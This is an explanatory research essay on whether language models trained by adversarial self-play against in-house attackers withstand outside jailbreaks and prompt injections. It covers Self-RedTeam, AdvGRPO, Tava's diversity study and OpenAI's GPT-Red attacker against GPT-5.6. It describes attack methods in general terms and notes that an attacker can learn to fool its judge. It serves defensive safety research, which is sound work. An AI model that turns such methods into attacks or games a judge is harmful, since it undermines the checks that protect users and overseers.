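Nobody appears to have tested directly whether training on model-written text makes a model easier for an outside adversary to exploit. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and they say robustness still needs testing. The Phi result is the closest evidence, since anyone can ask a factual question and a made-up answer can do harm. But the Phi models trained on synthetic text alone, whereas developers usually mix it with human text.

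A direct test could compare two models of the same size, one trained on human text and the other on a rewritten version of it. Researchers would list the facts that the rewriting left out, along with equally rare facts that it kept. They would give an adversary the same number of attempts to make each model fail. If the model trained on rewritten text failed more often only on the omitted facts, the missing text would be the likely cause. If it failed more often on both kinds, the cause would be something else about the rewritten text, such as its style.

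## Does a language model trained to attack itself withstand outsiders?

Some developers train an adversary against their language model, usually while the model is still learning. One model, the attacker, writes inputs meant to make another model, the defender, misbehave. A judge, usually a third model, decides whether each attack worked. Training rewards the attacker for successes and the defender for resisting, and then the process repeats. The defender also gets harmless requests to answer, so it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

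Most of the attacks are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak gets a model to give harmful help that it should refuse. A prompt injection gets a model to obey someone who has no authority over it, such as the author of a web page it is reading. If a copy of the defender writes the attacks, they are a self-generated curriculum. A hole would then be a kind of attack that the copy rarely or never writes but an outsider could.

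### Held-out attacks and new attackers

Researchers usually test the finished defender on held-out attacks, which it didn't train on. This shows whether it has learned more than the examples it practised on. But if the same attacker wrote both the training and test attacks, both sets probably leave out the same kinds of attack. Attacks written before the defender was finished also can't have been designed to exploit the weaknesses that remain after training.

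Suppose ten kinds of attack each work 40% of the time on an untrained defender, but the attacker writes only three of them. Training on those three cuts their success rate to 2%. Held-out attacks from the same attacker will then succeed about 2% of the time, but the other seven kinds may still succeed 40% of the time.

A harder test is to freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it. The Go program KataGo almost stopped losing to an earlier ring adversary, but it lost most of its games to a newly trained one.

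Some tests fall in between. The attacker can send trial attacks to the finished defender and revise them during an attempt, but its own training has ended, so unlike the Go adversaries, it doesn't get better at beating this defender from one attempt to the next.

### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender has to tell whether the request is harmful.

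They also prove that this kind of self-play would produce a safe defender if it reached a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the judge scores a harmful answer below 0, a refusal 0 and a safe, helpful answer above 0, and the attacker wants a low score. The defender can always get 0 by refusing, so its average score at equilibrium is at least 0. If some prompt led to a score below that average, the attacker would switch to it, and the pair wouldn't be at equilibrium. So no prompt can produce an answer that the judge considers harmful.

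Like Robinson's theorem about fictitious play, this describes where training would end up, not how close a real run gets to that point. It also covers only harm that the judge detects.

The real runs stopped well short of it. For a model with 14 billion parameters, self-play cut the success rate of disguised requests in WildJailbreak, a public collection, from 74% to 37%. Those requests were held out of training, but the plain requests used in training came from the same collection. Liu and colleagues also used X-Teaming, an attack program that plans over several messages and adjusts to the replies. Its success rate fell only from 76% to 66%. X-Teaming adapts to the finished defender but doesn't train against it, so an attacker that did might do better.

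### Attackers lose variety

Self-play gave Liu's team more varied attacks than training an attacker against a fixed defender. The attacker facing a fixed defender used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% with self-play.

Other forms of joint training have worked less well. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained separate attackers and defenders at Microsoft using a method called AdvGRPO. The attackers settled on a few ways of presenting a request, much as R-Zero's proposer settled on one template for its maths questions. A bonus for less predictable word choices increased variety slightly but was hard to tune. Another method kept the word choices unpredictable, but the main strategy stayed the same.

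The table shows how often attacks from four public collections succeeded against one 7-billion-parameter model after different kinds of training. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) introduced AdvGame, which also trains two separate models.

| Safety training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% |
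| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion-parameter attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion-parameter attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% |

All of these are held-out tests. AdvGRPO nearly eliminated successes on WildGuardTest but left about a quarter of the DAN jailbreaks working. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow range may be the reason, since DAN's jailbreaks are unlike the attacks in training. They didn't test this by training a defender against a more varied attacker. (The Self-RedTeam row may be too pessimistic, because Liu's team reports 22% on DAN for its own model of this size.)

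Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed the loss of variety through three training runs. Each run had 12 rounds, with two updates to the attacker and one to the defender per round. After every attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful goals, and an embedding model measured how far apart the attacks for the same goal were. (Identical texts are 0 apart.)

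| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance before training | 0.221 | 0.228 | 0.235 |
| Mean distance after training | 0.143 | 0.137 | 0.143 |
| First attack succeeds, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First attack succeeds, after training | 73% | 58% | 81% |

In two of the runs, variety rose well above its starting level before it fell. Some of the later fall occurred because the attacks got longer, and longer texts tend to score as more alike. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, variety fell by about 30% instead of nearly 40%. By the end, the most common broad strategy made up 79% of the successful attacks in one run and 32% in another.

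The table gives success rates against the original, untrained defender, so it doesn't show how robust the trained one became. During training, though, the attacker's success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% to 40%, so the defender evidently wasn't keeping up. No run used a fixed defender for comparison, so it's unclear whether training the two together contributed to the narrowing.

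If one kind of attack works 60% of the time and another 40%, an attacker gets more reward by writing only the first. Once the defender learns to resist that kind, the attacker should switch to the second, but by then it may hardly ever write it. AdvGRPO and Tava's method both generate a group of attempts at the same goal and reinforce the better ones. If the attacker writes the second kind once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 has a 98% chance of containing none, so there is usually nothing to reinforce. The defender then gets almost no practice against an attack that would work 40% of the time.

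### GPT-Red

OpenAI has tried this kind of training on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker trained mainly to find prompt injections. OpenAI built it from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. Training it took about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

In each training episode, a defender works on an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing files. GPT-Red gets a harmful goal and control of one piece of content that the defender will read. It can test attacks on the defender before submitting a final one. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real outsider couldn't carry out. GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack works, and the defender gets one for resisting it and finishing the task.

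A smaller experiment compared defenders trained against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model instructed to attack, a frozen model that could also try out and revise its attacks, and a model that kept learning. Defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust to held-out prompt injections. This is good evidence for letting the attacker learn, but Wallace and colleagues don't report training a new attacker against each group of defenders, which would show how much of the advantage carries over to outside attackers.

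Later versions of the learning attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, old or new, so the attackers didn't seem to be cycling through the same strategies.

Training against a single defender often made the attacker fall back on a narrow class of attacks. Adding more defenders, especially ones that were robust to different things, led it to look for each one's particular weakness. The researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each on the other eight. Many didn't transfer, which suggests that the attacks were varied, although the researchers describe the single-defender runs as preliminary and don't measure how much variety the extra defenders added. The setup is also the reverse of AlphaStar's league, because one attacker faces many defenders. It may not learn a strategy that all of them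 resist, even if that strategy would work on a new defender.

### How well does GPT-5.6 hold up?

According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company finished training GPT-Red before using its attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red therefore never learned from GPT-5.6.

OpenAI made the held-out tests fairly demanding. It sorted one set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also excluded whole collections of tasks from training, including all those involving coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half the attacks in every held-out set and 89% in the best case, a large improvement on earlier models. However, GPT-Red wrote both the training attacks and the test attacks.

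OpenAI then let GPT-Red attack the finished model directly. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, failed on 0.05% of prompt injections that arrived as chat messages. For attacks hidden in outside content, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a success rate of 3.77%. These are averages per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 3.77% chance each time would succeed at least once in 20 tries with a probability of

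$$1-(1-0.0377)^{20}\approx 0.54$$

The successes probably cluster in a few scenarios, which would make the model weaker than average in those and stronger in the others. The tests left out the additional safeguards in OpenAI's products. Because GPT-Red could revise its attacks, the results are stronger evidence than a fixed set of attacks would give, but everything it had learned came from attacking other models.

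The main evidence from human attackers also comes from a held-out test. OpenAI replayed attacks from a 2025 public competition, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. However, the competitors had no access to GPT-5.6, and in OpenAI's comparison human attacks had worked in only 13% of scenarios against the much older GPT-5.1, while GPT-Red succeeded in 84%. Live attempts by outsiders are harder to find. Willison (2026) describes a test in which people emailed an AI agent to try to make it leak a secret, and all 6,000 attempts failed. But that agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which isn't known to have had self-play safety training.

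GPT-5.6's gains don't seem to have extended to jailbreaks, on which GPT-Red had less training. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol about the same as GPT-5.5 in tests that use strategies from OpenAI's own attack exercises. OpenAI regards these results as provisional because it is still changing the test, but they fit the pattern in Go, where training on one attack did little to protect against the next.

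### The nearest thing to a new attacker

The best available evidence from a newly trained attacker concerns GPT-5.5. OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (its two accounts differ on which). It then trained GPT-Red against a group of finished models that included GPT-5.5, and GPT-Red found working attacks on all of them. Wallace and colleagues report that it did so reliably, although newer models resisted better than older ones. GPT-5.5 therefore still had weaknesses that a new attacker could find, even after training against several generations of in-house attackers.

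GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, which no outsider could have used, and it had more training than its predecessors, so this isn't quite an outside attack.

GPT-5.6 hasn't faced the same test in any published work, but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, may have. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI used its latest attackers to check Astra's resistance to jailbreaks. The overview gives no success rates for that check and doesn't specify whether the attackers had trained against Astra.

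### What a test like the Go experiments would need

To test this, someone would have to freeze a finished defender and train an attacker only on its successes against that defender. The attacker should start from a different model and never see the developer's own attacks, or it may inherit the same gaps. It could first train against an earlier, weaker version of the defender, as the Go adversaries did. People should check a sample of the attacks judged successful, because an attacker can also learn to fool the judge.

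Researchers would need to train attackers against both the self-play defender and a second defender that is identical except that it had no self-play training, then compare how much computation it takes to reach the same success rate against each. A success rate against the first defender alone wouldn't show whether self-play helped. To show that the training left a hole, they would also have to search the self-play defender's training attacks for the kind that worked. If that kind was common there, the training didn't omit it, and the failure has some other cause.

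Outsiders can train an attacker against a model without access to its internal workings. Bullwinkel's team trained attackers against GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, using only its replies. The best one raised its success rate from about 60% to 90% on two collections of harmful goals. GPT-4.1 isn't known to have had self-play training, so this result shows that the method works but isn't evidence that self-play fails. The team also had its own jointly trained defenders but tested them only on the public collections.

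The missing test would take little compute for models of that size, since each of Tava's training jobs ran on one graphics processor. It would take far more for a model like GPT-5.6, but OpenAI already uses compute on that scale. Its search for jailbreaks before the GPT-5.6 release took over 700,000 GPU-hours. An outside team would probably also need the company's permission to send so many attacks to a live service.
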